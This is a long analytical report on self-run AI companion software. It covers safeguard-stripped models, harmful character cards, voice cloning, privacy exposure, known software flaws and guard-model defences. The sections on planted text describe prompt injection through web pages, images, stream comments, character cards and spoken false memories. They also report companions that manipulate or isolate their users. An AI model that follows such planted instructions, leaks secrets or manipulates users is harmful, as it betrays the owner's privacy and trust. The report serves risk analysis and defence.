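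Experts disagree about how harmful such role-play is when the user is an adult and no real child is involved. Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai, told *Fortune* that it might protect real children by giving people an alternative, but said it was too soon for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, thought it could make real abuse more likely by "lowering the bar of access". Neither offered data that would settle the matter. Their disagreement does not cover child users, because a real child is then taking part in the sexual conversation.

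### Characters that encourage self-harm or violence

Some characters are dangerous because of what their creators wrote. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of small companion and role-play sites and found characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

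When a character card instructs the model to encourage suicide, an unaltered model may drop the character if the user seems to be in danger, though not always. A model with its safeguards removed is less likely to do so. The card would also shape what the companion says unprompted, so a user who had decided not to discuss suicide that evening could hear the companion raise it anyway.

Someone can also train a hateful character into the model itself. HitlerGPT is a free application on GitHub that uses a small open-weight model with extra training on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested it with 192 hateful prompts, and it answered nearly all of them, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. The result shows how easily a hobbyist can make such a character, but the test did not measure whether talking to one makes people more violent.

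There is little evidence that models with their safeguards removed have contributed to actual violence. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, but the claim is anonymous and therefore weak evidence. In the best-documented case of a companion encouraging violence, Jaswant Singh Chail used Replika, a hosted service, so this can happen without anyone downloading an altered model.

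### Imitating real people

A companion can also harm someone who has never used it. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 apps advertising AI companionship in Apple's and Google's app stores and tried 30 of them. Their threat model, a structured list of what could go wrong and for whom, separates harms that an app causes its users from harms that users cause other people, such as copying a real person's face, voice or personality without permission.

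Of the 30 apps, 14 could base a companion's appearance on a photograph. Five of these also let users control the companion's body or clothing, which could allow them to make fake sexual images of the person in the photograph. Three apps offered voice cloning or accepted voice recordings, and all three were among the ten most reviewed. On one app, the researchers found a companion with the real name and picture of a social media influencer.

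Brigham and colleagues didn't try to misuse these features, for legal and ethical reasons, so their study shows what the apps make possible but not how often people misuse them. They also left out software that people install from outside the app stores.

Much of the risk carries over to self-run companions. A user could clone an ex-partner's voice with Open-LLM-VTuber and add a card describing their personality and a file of facts from old messages. The companion could then say affectionate or sexual things that the real person never would, and the ex-partner might never find out.

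Removing a model's safeguards has little to do with the companion's voice, since a model that refuses to write sexual dialogue limits only the words. A company can add its own checks, but they can make mistakes. When researchers gave Character.AI's video tool an AI-generated picture, it warned them that the picture seemed to show a real person.

Some users may have a more sympathetic reason for copying a voice, such as wanting to hear a dead parent again. Still, Brigham and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people objected to AI imitations made without consent, whatever the purpose. The danger to others grows if recordings leave the home, because family members could mistake them for the real person and classmates could use them to humiliate someone.

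### Teenagers and unrestricted companions

After Character.AI stopped under-18s from talking to its characters in 2025, many teenagers asked on Reddit where else they could go. Developers of smaller services went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January 2026, told the Bureau that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was trying to profit from it. He said HereHaven's core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

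OpenCharacter is the closest of these services to software that users run themselves. Minh Luong built the open-source platform alone and let users connect models they chose, including models without safeguards, which would "pretty much say anything". Luong gained the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Luong says the platform has since grown to 100,000 users. It now has a new owner.

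Luong could read users' conversations and found some of them disturbing. Most were romantic or sexual role-play, and the users seemed young. The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, while the top 1% spent three or four hours.

All these figures come from Luong. OpenCharacter didn't collect users' ages, so the number of children who took part in sexual role-play is unknown. The Bureau doesn't report how many people used a model with its safeguards removed. The account shows that a single developer can offer unrestricted backends to a large and apparently young audience without checking anyone's age.

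Other small services do little to check age, and many only ask users to tick a box. AICHIKI, a role-play app run by a married couple in Romania, recently raised its stated minimum age from 13 to 16, but Rudolf Fancsiki, one of the couple, thought stricter checks would drive users away. Of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues studied, 24 had an adult rating in the app stores, but five of those never asked the user's age. Only two of the 30 offered verification by an outside company, and it was optional.

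A hosted service can do better on at least some points. In tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ChatGPT's mode for teenagers refused sexual role-play and romantic relationships, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). But most of its other safeguards failed, and alerts to parents about self-harm rarely arrived. OpenAI objects to how the group tested the alerts.

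A teenager who wants to run their own companion faces mainly technical obstacles, which a gaming computer and an online guide can overcome. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users already teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards. There are no figures on how many teenagers do so, and a phone app is probably easier for most of them.

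### The case for removing safeguards

Many people want these models for harmless reasons. Novelists need murderous and abusive characters who sound convincing, and adults may want erotic stories about other adults. Running an altered model at home also lets them write this material without a company reading the drafts.

Researchers also have uses for altered models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, cites catching criminals and studying cyberattacks, and Hunter suggests that police could simulate terrorist plots. Goel and colleagues had to suppress refusals to find out what happens to a suicidal user when a model doesn't refuse.

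Ordinary models also refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about biology and computer security. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes Abliteration, a start-up that sells an altered model to people with such complaints.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This is a reason to let people run models that companies do not control, but a weaker reason to remove all safeguards from a companion used by a depressed teenager.

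Most of the benefits of removing safeguards do not require removing all of them. Abliteration says that its own models still refuse to produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright's source for this is a spokesperson, not a test, but if it is true, a developer can drop many refusals and keep the ones that matter most to a companion's user. Developers may find it harder to decide what to refuse in fiction, because a serious novel about suicide needs scenes that a blanket rule would block.

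For suicidal users, instructing a model how to respond is a better remedy for needless refusals than removing its safeguards. Goel and colleagues gave eight unaltered models instructions, written with clinicians' help, on how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and suggest support. Faulty replies became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often refused less. A companion's owner could put similar instructions in the system prompt, though the researchers did not test whether they still work once refusal has been suppressed.

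## Microphones, memories and tools as security risks

Many people who run language models at home do so partly to keep personal data away from companies. A companion makes that harder than an ordinary chatbot because it may listen all day, watch a room or a screen, and keep notes on its owner. Some default settings send part of this information to companies. A companion may also read text written by strangers, such as web pages and character cards, and that text can influence what it does with its owner's private information.

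### What stays at home and what leaves

Open-LLM-VTuber's standard voice needs the internet even when the language model and speech recogniser run at home. The voice comes from Edge TTS, free software that uses an online Microsoft service, as its developer rany2 explains in *edge-tts*. Microsoft's servers therefore receive the companion's replies, which can reveal much of what the user said. If a user confides a medical result, their own words stay on the computer, but Microsoft receives the reply "I'm so sorry the biopsy was positive".

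Open-LLM-VTuber's *Speech Synthesis (TTS)* labels Edge TTS "Online, No API Key Required". Because it needs no account, a user may never notice that a company is involved. The same guide lists several voices that run entirely on the user's computer, and choosing one of them keeps the replies there. For cloned voices, GPT-SoVITS works locally, while ElevenLabs and SiliconFlow require the user to upload a recording. Someone who used either service to copy an ex-partner's voice would also be giving the recording to a company.

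The user's speech can also leave the device. Open-LLM-VTuber needs only an access key to use a remote model and a remote speech recogniser, so the least private setup is one of the easiest to install.

Some browsers send audio to a remote server by default for speech recognition, according to MDN's *SpeechRecognition*, a reference page for web developers. The "Browser" option described in SillyTavern's *Speech Recognition* may therefore send a user's voice off the device, although its name sounds local. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, announced a way for websites to require recognition on the device, but it protects users only if the application turns it on. SillyTavern still has older options for running a recogniser at home, but its developers have marked them as deprecated, meaning they discourage their use.

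GLaDOS's camera is off unless the user turns it on. It then takes a picture every five seconds by default and GLaDOS checks whether the scene has changed. If it has, a small image model on the same computer writes a new description to replace the previous one. The pictures stay on the computer, but the description goes into every request to the language model.

With a remote model, the provider might therefore read that somebody is sitting at a desk with a mug and a laptop. Changes in the scene also trigger the loop that lets GLaDOS speak unprompted, which sends a request even when the companion says nothing. A provider could learn when people get up, go out and come home, even on a day when nobody speaks to the companion.

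Open-LLM-VTuber can capture the screen as well as the room, so a screenshot may include an open email, a bank balance or a friend's private message. If the backend is a remote model that accepts images, the screenshot itself would presumably be sent to that model.

| Information | Stays on the computer | Goes to an outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of speech | GLaDOS; Open-LLM-VTuber's standard recogniser | Open-LLM-VTuber or SillyTavern with a remote recogniser; SillyTavern's "Browser" option in some browsers |
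| The companion's replies, sent to a voice service | GLaDOS; Open-LLM-VTuber with a local voice | Open-LLM-VTuber's standard voice |
| Camera view in GLaDOS | Pictures | Descriptions, if the language model is remote |
| Transcripts and stored facts | Saved files; requests to a local model | Whatever the application includes in requests to a remote model |
| Recordings for voice cloning | GPT-SoVITS | ElevenLabs; SiliconFlow |

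Even when everything in the middle column applies, a companion that searches the web still sends its search terms to a search engine.

### People who never agreed to it

Because GLaDOS can't tell one voice from another, it transcribes what a guest says near the microphone, and the model treats those words as the owner's. If a visiting friend says she is pregnant, GLaDOS may save a note that its owner is pregnant.

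The friend is unlikely to notice, because GLaDOS has no wake word. SillyTavern poses less risk to visitors because its user clicks a button to start recording. One of its speech options, now deprecated, could also ignore anything that did not begin with a chosen trigger word.

Family members are exposed to the companion's microphone for much longer than guests are. Whoever runs the companion may be able to read what the rest of the family said while they were alone at home. In most homes this is embarrassing at worst, but it could give a controlling partner a written record of someone's private phone calls, and the partner would have an innocent reason to own the program. There are no figures on how often this happens.

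A companion can also reveal information to the wrong person. The chip designer Arm published a tutorial for building a household assistant with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can take orders through messaging apps and carry out tasks unprompted. The tutorial treats household data as shared and sets up no separate access for each family member. Its example is a reminder to have the boiler inspected, which is safe for everyone in the house to know. A companion's memory is more likely to include what somebody said about their marriage, and GLaDOS has no basis for withholding that from the spouse.

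Messages to Arm's assistant also travel through Telegram, although the model and the memory are at home.

### Systems that strangers can reach

Users have to let the model accept connections from other devices if they want to talk to a companion from a phone or run the model on a more powerful computer in another room. A mistake in these settings can expose the model to the whole internet.

In March 2025, the security company UpGuard searched for copies of llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models, that were reachable over the internet (UpGuard, 2025). About 400 were online at a time. On 117 of them, anyone could open a debugging page that displays the text the model has received. The developers of llama.cpp strongly advise against enabling that page for real use. UpGuard read what the servers displayed and sent them no prompts.

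Most of the 117 exposed very little. Fifty showed the same test question about physics and 44 showed no text. But three were running long erotic role-plays, each on a different model. UpGuard recorded the two busiest once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios sexualised fictional children aged 7 to 12.

Five in 108 is a poor estimate of how common such role-play is, because all the scenarios came from two servers with unknown owners. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that UpGuard thought individuals might be running the servers. But the exposed messages were in at least five languages, which suggests more than one person was using them.

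The messages contained no usernames, but one system prompt called the human character "Josh", which could be an invented name or the user's own. A person who role-plays under their real first name and mentions their job or town may be easy to identify. Adam Dodge, who founded an organisation against technology-enabled abuse, told WIRED that such a leak would be "really good leverage to sextort someone", meaning to blackmail them with sexual material.

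UpGuard rated the overall risk from llama.cpp as low because so few of its servers were reachable. Ollama, the program that the GLaDOS and Open-LLM-VTuber projects suggest for running a model at home, had about 20,000 reachable servers at the time.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a longer search for Ollama servers reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days they observed 175,108 servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Home internet addresses often change, so the total may include some computers more than once.

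The researchers could see the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts, or about 2% of all the models observed, could enable harm. The harms included hacking, harassment, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. At least 201 servers had a standard "uncensored" prompt.

A system prompt shows what someone set a model up to do, but the researchers did not see how people then used the model. The counts probably also include few companions, because a companion application sends its character card with each request and does not need to store it with the model.

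SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers offered tool calling, and it regards tools on poorly protected servers as the most serious risk. This figure is less worrying for companions because the application, not the model, carries out tool calls. A stranger who can reach the model but not the application can make the model request an action, such as turning off a lamp, but the application won't carry it out. The stranger can still use the owner's computer and electricity to write spam.

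An open Ollama server does not normally show other people's messages, but *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from the data security company Cyera, disclosed a flaw in May that can expose them on servers without the fix. An attacker who sends such a server a specially made model file can obtain parts of its memory, including chats, system prompts and access keys. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 servers are reachable.

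Cyera says that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, but SentinelLABS says that it does so only after someone changes a setting. If SentinelLABS is right, a home user who kept the default settings was never exposed to this attack from another computer.

Some users change such settings because they are following a guide. In Open-LLM-VTuber's instructions for one GPT-SoVITS package, the command that starts the voice server includes an option that makes it accept connections from any network the computer is on. A home router would usually block strangers on the internet, but other devices on the same Wi-Fi, such as a guest's infected laptop, could connect.

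### When outside text acts as an instruction

Strangers can also influence a companion without connecting to the computer, by planting text for it to read. This is called prompt injection. It works because everything in a request reaches the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from sentences in a web page.

Suppose a user asks the companion to find a recipe, and the application fetches a page containing an instruction meant for AI systems, perhaps hidden from human readers. The model may treat the instruction as a request from the user and respond with a tool call. Because the call doesn't show what prompted it, the application runs it unless the developers have added a check, such as asking the user first.

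The damage from planted text depends on what the companion knows and what it can do. If its only tool tells the time, very little can happen. If its memory contains the user's secrets and it controls a browser logged in to the user's email, planted text could cause it to send those secrets to someone.

A companion with no tools could still pass on a lie. People are wary of a strange email about their bank account, but they may be less wary of the same message in a familiar voice from a character they have confided in for a year. This risk is greater for companions than for office assistants, because companions are designed to win users' affection.

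SentinelLABS points out that planted text can also be inside a picture. A companion that watches the screen would read whatever is there, including advertisements and spam.

Open-LLM-VTuber's *Bilibili Live Streaming Guide* describes an experimental feature that lets viewers on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, talk to the companion. The application handles their comments "just like processing normal text input", so it treats a stranger's comment the same way as a message from the owner. The owner can add special instructions for live streams, but the model receives these as more text and may follow a viewer's comment instead. Streamers should use a separate copy of the companion that has no private memories or control of the browser.

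A downloaded character card has more influence than a comment, because the application includes it in the system prompt of every request. According to WIRED, the scenarios in the UpGuard leak were hundreds of words long. Few people will read all of a file that long before chatting, so an instruction to ask for the user's address or recommend a certain paid website could easily go unnoticed.

Nobody appears to have measured how often planted text succeeds against a self-run companion. The rate would depend heavily on the model, so it could change whenever the user switched models.

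### False memories

Planted text does most of its harm in the conversation where the model reads it, unless the companion saves some of it. In GLaDOS, the danger then depends on how the text is saved. The program retrieves a stored fact only when a search finds it, so a false claim about the owner's dog would come up when the conversation turned to the dog. But the model also has a tool for changing the owner's saved preferences, which the program includes in every request. A false preference, such as that the owner wants all news from one website, could affect every later conversation.

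Summaries can make a false memory more convincing. If the companion reads on a web page that the owner's bank has a new telephone number, the summary of the conversation may keep the number but omit that it came from an unknown website. GLaDOS stores a source with each fact, which would help an owner who checked the list if the recorded source was the website and not just the conversation.

Saved facts remain after a change of model. If a user notices strange behaviour and switches to a safer model, the new model still receives the note behind it, without the page it came from or any particular reason to reject it. The user has to find and delete the note, and restoring the companion from a backup could bring it back.

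Planting a memory in a companion that listens to everyone takes no technical skill. A relative alone with an elderly owner's companion could tell it that the owner's sister has been stealing money, and the companion might repeat this for months to the owner, who trusts it.

### Flaws in the software, and files from strangers

Programming mistakes can be worse than a misled model, because an attacker can exploit them without persuading the model of anything. OSV's *CVE-2025-59053* (2025) describes a flaw in Project AIRI that let a malicious character card run commands on the user's computer, and rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. AIRI treated text from the card as working web code, and that code could reach a part of the program that starts other software, so a more cautious language model would not have helped. AIRI's developers fixed the flaw in their next test version.

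A flaw in SillyTavern put people at risk even if their copy had never been open to the internet. Visiting a malicious website while SillyTavern was running was enough to let the site read private chats, copy the user's access keys and install malicious extensions, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-59159*. These extensions could remain after the user closed the website.

SillyTavern's developers responded in version 1.13.4 with a setting that blocks the attack. They left it off by default so that existing installations would keep working, according to *CVE-2025-59159 Detail*, an entry in NVD, a US government database. Users who installed the update without turning on the setting may still have been vulnerable.

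Two more SillyTavern flaws became public in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44650* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one that let an outsider delete all of a user's extensions without logging in under the default settings. Version 1.18.0 fixed it. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34524*, the other let a logged-in user read or delete the access keys and settings in their account's folder. Version 1.17.0 fixed that flaw.

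These notices describe what an attacker could do and are not evidence that anyone has done it. A program with four published flaws may be no less safe than one with none, since researchers tend to examine popular software most closely.

Letting users connect any backend creates another security risk. TechRadar's *This WebUI vulnerability allows remote code execution* describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a general chat program that also works with many models. If a user connected it to a malicious model server, the server's operator could take over the user's account and sometimes run code. Open WebUI has since released a fix.

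A dishonest operator of a model server can do harm even if the application has no flaws, because the server receives the user's private history with each request and the application acts on the tool calls the server sends back. Someone who copies the address of a free, unfiltered model from a forum is trusting whoever runs it with that history and those tool calls. SillyTavern's quickest setup generates replies on volunteers' computers, so the volunteers must also receive the text being answered.

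Downloading the model avoids the dishonest server, but the model file itself can be dangerous. Besides the weights, it may contain a template for formatting conversations. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability reported in llama-cpp-python can lead to remote code execution* describes a 2024 flaw in how one popular package handled these templates. The flaw could let an attacker run code and potentially affected more than 6,000 models. People who want a model without safeguards have particular reason to be careful because they usually download it from an individual's account instead of the original developer's.

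Users without a powerful computer may use a free voice or model through an app on a site such as Hugging Face. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 such apps on three sites for *Your Space is My Zone*. They found backdoors (hidden code that gives an outsider access) in 27, about one in 36,000. Some backdoors had been there for over a year and had spread when other people copied the app.

Carelessness seems more common than malice on these sites. Anyone could read some apps' logs, which can include the messages that users type. Gu and colleagues identified 936 apps that may have leaked access keys through their logs, even though the developers had followed the site's official advice. The study covered apps of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many people use these apps with a companion.

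### Compared with a hosted service

A hosted companion service stores all its users' conversations in one place. Its staff may be able to read them, as the developer of OpenCharacter could, and one break-in can expose every user. When a self-run companion leaks, it usually exposes one household or a small group. UpGuard's search of the whole internet found three role-play servers.

A companion can avoid almost all the risks of a hosted service if its model, speech recogniser, voice and memory all run at home, and it has no web tools and accepts no outside connections. No company then has a copy of the chats to read, sell or lose. This protects users better than any promise in a privacy policy, and it is available to anyone with a good enough computer and the patience to check each setting.

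People who check only some of the settings may be worse off than with a hosted service. A user whose language model, speech recognition and voice generation all run remotely could be sharing data with three companies, while Replika's users share the same kind of data with one. That user also has to install security updates and, in SillyTavern's case, find and turn on a protective setting, which a hosted service's staff would do for everyone.

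Running everything at home protects privacy well against companies and their employees, but much less against a parent, partner or flatmate who shares the computer, because the chats are saved on it and the companion may answer anyone who talks to it. For a teenager hiding a pregnancy from a violent father, a hosted service on a locked phone could well be safer.

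## Safeguards inside the application

Every reply from the model passes through the application's code before the user hears it. Developers can use that code to check each reply, limit how often the companion speaks and require approval before it uses a tool. These measures work with any model the user connects, even one stripped of its own safeguards.

### Checking a reply before the voice reads it

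Programs such as GLaDOS already pass each finished sentence to the voice synthesiser, so a guard model could conveniently check each one before it is spoken. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that works this way with text. The program holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer while the guard reads the user's message and everything the model has written so far. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the program releases the sentence. The backend writes the next sentence during the check, so the user waits for the guard only at the start of a reply.

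SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, with rates from about 4% to 15% across test sets. These tests cover general harms, such as help with crimes, not how a companion treats its user.

Some guards check more often, such as the one in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which classifies each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. Yu and colleagues object that judging fragments of a sentence leads to unstable decisions. A spoken companion would gain little from such frequent checks because the speech synthesiser receives whole sentences.

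*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that saves work by reading the language model's internal calculations. This guard is tied to a particular model and can't work with a remote model that returns only text. An application that can run on any model therefore needs a separate guard that reads the text.

### A guard trained on companions' failures

A general guard looks for things like slurs and instructions for making weapons, so it can miss a companion telling its user, "Your sister is jealous of us, so don't call her back." Liao and colleagues built CompanionGuard to catch remarks like this, using the conversations in which models had failed the team's CompanionEval test.

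Suppose a companion behaves well for three turns and forbids the user to see her sister in the fourth. The researchers make two training examples from this conversation:

1. The conversation up to the end of the third turn, labelled safe.
2. The same conversation up to the end of the fourth turn, labelled unsafe, with the category "control".

One way to train a guard model is to cut each harmful conversation off after the companion's first harmful reply and use it as an unsafe example. The same conversation without that last exchange serves as a safe example, unless the companion's first reply was already harmful. Because the two versions differ by a single exchange, the guard has to learn what made that exchange harmful and can't simply treat a tense conversation as unsafe. A guard trained this way wrongly flagged 27.05% of safe examples, compared with 45.90% for one trained on whole conversations.

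The method produced 17,703 examples. The researchers kept 857 for testing and used the rest to fine-tune Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The training took about half an hour on eight data-centre processors.

The table compares the result with other systems that received the same list of harms. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe replies caught. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 13 kinds of harm and for safe replies, so it also measures whether the guard identifies the right kind of harm. The last row shows what a guard would score if it flagged every reply, calculated from the make-up of the test set.

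| System | Accuracy (%) | F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.51 | 77.46 | 68.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.01 | 78.33 | 57.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.38 | 78.61 | 55.87 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 59.63 | 58.51 | 37.36 |
| Llama Guard 3, without the extra training | 46.67 | 26.41 | 20.20 |
| A guard that flags everything | 61.6 | 76.2 | n/a |

CompanionGuard is much better than the others at identifying the type of harm. However, deciding whether to play a sentence mostly depends on detecting whether it is harmful at all, and on that task CompanionGuard's F1 of 77.46 is barely above the score for flagging everything. The published figures imply that it caught about 74% of the unsafe replies while flagging 27% of the safe ones.

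It was good at recognising control (F1 of 78.12) and infidelity (76.40), weaker on manipulation (46.15) and poor on disregard (24.00), which covers dismissing or ignoring the user's feelings. No other system did better on disregard, so all of them would often miss a companion's dismissive reply to news of a death.

CompanionGuard did worse on CompanionHarm, a set of 1,391 real companion conversations, where its macro-F1 fell to 19.11 and its F1 for unsafe conversations to 41.96. The second score and its accuracy of 73.54% imply that it caught about 133 of the 420 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged about 81 of the 971 safe ones. A guard that flagged nothing would have been 69.8% accurate.

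The training data may explain part of the drop. Language models wrote both sides of every training conversation, with one side written to provoke failures. A language model also assigned the labels, so CompanionGuard may have learned that model's biases.

### General models as judges

A developer could skip the special training and ask an ordinary language model whether each reply is safe. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Each model had to choose one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm".

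GPT-4o chose correctly 86% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 26%. Larger models generally did better, but letting models reason before they answered did not reliably help. In a more controlled comparison, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) similarly found that removing a guard's reasoning did not reduce its accuracy. This is good news for home users, because reasoning is slow.

The models differed even more in how often they raised false alarms. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% of the safe conversations (417 of 465). Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on most home computers, flagged only 3%, but its overall accuracy of 53% implies that it put only about two-fifths of the harmful conversations in the right category.

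Manipulation was the hardest to identify. When the best of the 20 models labelled a conversation as manipulation, it was right only 75% of the time. Some models also mistook fiction for harm, an error SillyTavern's users would often see. In one safe conversation, a user and Replika acted out a horror story about a human sacrifice, and several models classified it as physical aggression.

These false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday chat. Ren and colleagues chose conversations that at least four out of six smaller models had already flagged, so the safe ones are mostly cases that models tend to misclassify. The set also counts sexual conversations as harmful even when the user enjoyed them, which many adults with a companion would dispute. CompanionGuard's training did not treat welcome sexual talk as misconduct, which may partly explain its modest F1 of 59.32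 on the same conversations.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports a better balance with SHIELD, a supervisor that uses an existing language model to look for early signs of an unhealthy relationship. SHIELD reduced inappropriate behaviour by 50 to 79% and left 95% of appropriate exchanges alone. Its materials are openly available, so volunteer developers could adapt them.

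### Why most alarms would be false

Even a guard much better than CompanionGuard would usually be wrong when it raised an alarm, because most of what a companion says is harmless. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 remarks are unsafe, and that a guard catches 90% of unsafe remarks and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

- Of the 10 unsafe remarks, it flags 9.
- Of the 990 safe remarks, it flags 49.5.
- It raises about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them (15%) are right.

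The table repeats the calculation with CompanionGuard's results.

| Guard | Unsafe remarks caught, out of 10 | Safe remarks flagged, out of 990 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| CompanionGuard, rates from its own test | 7.4 | 268 | 2.7% |
| CompanionGuard, rates from CompanionHarm | 3.2 | 83 | 3.7% |

The middle row is probably too pessimistic, because the safe examples in that test end just before a companion misbehaves, and an ordinary chat about dinner should be easier to recognise as safe. But if only 0.1% of remarks were unsafe, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct, even with the better guard.

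How much a false alarm matters depends on what the application does with it. If the companion was about to speak unprompted, the application can drop the remark without the user ever knowing, so a strict guard on unprompted speech has almost no downside. If the user has asked a question, silence would seem like a fault, so the application should request another reply from the backend, which takes a few seconds. A spoken warning after each alarm would be the worst choice, because most people would turn the guard off within a day.

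A second, slower model could check only the flagged remarks, as *PGuard* describes. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms in the illustration and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 8 correct and 5 false alarms would remain. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because many models struggle with manipulation.

### Delay and memory on a home computer

A guard model and the backend take up memory at the same time. CompanionGuard's 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at full precision (two bytes per parameter), or 4 gigabytes plus some working memory when compressed to half a byte each. Qwen 2.5, the example backend for Open-LLM-VTuber, already needs 4.7 gigabytes, so even the compressed guard would not fit beside it on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. A guard half the size, like SentGuard, might just fit. Neither project reports how much accuracy its guard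 loses when compressed.

Each check adds negligible delay in a data centre. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check on a single specialised processor. The guard outputs its verdict as one token, so processing the conversation takes up nearly all of that time.

Reading takes much longer on a computer without a good graphics card. At 100 tokens a second, a speed assumed for illustration, reading a 1,000-token conversation takes ten seconds. If the program saves its earlier work and reads only a new 20-token sentence, the check takes a fifth of a second, which is still a third of GLaDOS's 600-millisecond target for the whole response.

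After the first sentence, a spoken companion has more time to check its output than a text chatbot does. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) judges a guard by whether it can decide before the backend produces the next token, which takes a fraction of a second. Reading a sentence aloud takes several seconds, and the guard can check the next sentence in that time. However, the guard and the backend slow each other down if they share a processor.

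Smaller guards are faster but can process less text at once. The one in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* is light enough to run on a robot, but it can process at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. That limit would exclude what the user said an hour ago, so the guard might not detect the companion lying about it. A remote guard avoids this problem but gives another company a copy of the conversation.

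None of this machinery appears in dnhkng's description of GLaDOS, where sentences go straight from the language model to the voice.

### Observers that correct the next reply

GLaDOS has an observer agent, which runs on its own schedule and adds its adjustments to later requests. dnhkng calls it "Constitutional AI", a term for steering a model with written principles, but the project's overview doesn't list the principles, the behaviour the agent monitors or the limits on its adjustments. The agent could be meant to stop the companion from being cruel, or to keep its personality sarcastic.

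The observer can't stop a harmful sentence from being spoken, because it never delays the conversation. *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, a guide from LiveKit, which sells tools for voice agents, describes this limitation in a similar design. In that design, a slower and more capable model reads the transcript while the main model answers. If the slower model finds a problem, it adds an instruction that affects the next reply.

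LiveKit's example is a support line for a taxi service, and developers who copied it for a companion would need to change two things. The example checks only what the caller says, on the grounds that the agent's replies need no monitoring, but a companion's replies are the main concern. It also adds each type of warning only once per call, which is not often enough for a companion that runs for months.

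An observer's correction is also just more text in the prompt, and a model may ignore it. *Personalized Constitutionally Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, 2025) describes a stricter agent that checks a model's plans against chosen rules before the model carries them out. The agent reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard tests made up of harmful requests. This is weak evidence that it would stop a companion from mistreating someone unprompted.

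Observers are better suited than guards to detecting slow changes in a relationship. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Other companions claimed that only they could understand the user, or that family and friends would not. A guard that reads one sentence at a time might reasonably allow each of these remarks. An observer with a month of transcripts could count them and tell the user, for example, that the companion had criticised her friends 14 times that month.

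### Limiting how often it speaks

Developers can limit unprompted speech with a few lines of code. The limits work however badly the model behaves, and they need almost no memory. If each remark has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a user has a 62% chance of hearing at least one harmful remark in eight hours at AITuberKit's default rate. A cap of six remarks a day reduces the chance to 0.6% per day.

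ClawSoul, a companion that users run themselves and that sends messages through a web page or Telegram, caps unprompted messages. Its sample configuration allows six a day and none between midnight and 8 a.m. ScalyClaw, which has similar settings, allows three a day, at least four hours apart, but its quiet hours are off by default.

A cap of six messages suits text better than voice. Someone who wants company during a film would find six remarks too few, and the cap should never block a medication reminder. A spoken companion could have an hourly limit that the user can raise for an evening and that doesn't apply to reminders.

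A more flexible limit is to have the companion back off when the user doesn't respond. If it doubled its wait after every unanswered remark, starting from 30 seconds, it would speak nine times in eight hours instead of 960. The drawback is that a person who is listening contentedly also gives no answer.

According to Synthetic Heart's *Grillo — Chat Observer Beat*, the program by default waits up to 12 hours for a reply before it messages the same person again. The developers had removed this restriction because it silenced the companion almost completely, but they restored it with a time limit after the program kept sending hourly messages to people who had not answered. But once the limit allows a message, the model's instructions are not to stay silent just because it has nothing new to say. GLaDOS, by contrast, gives its model a tool for doing nothing.

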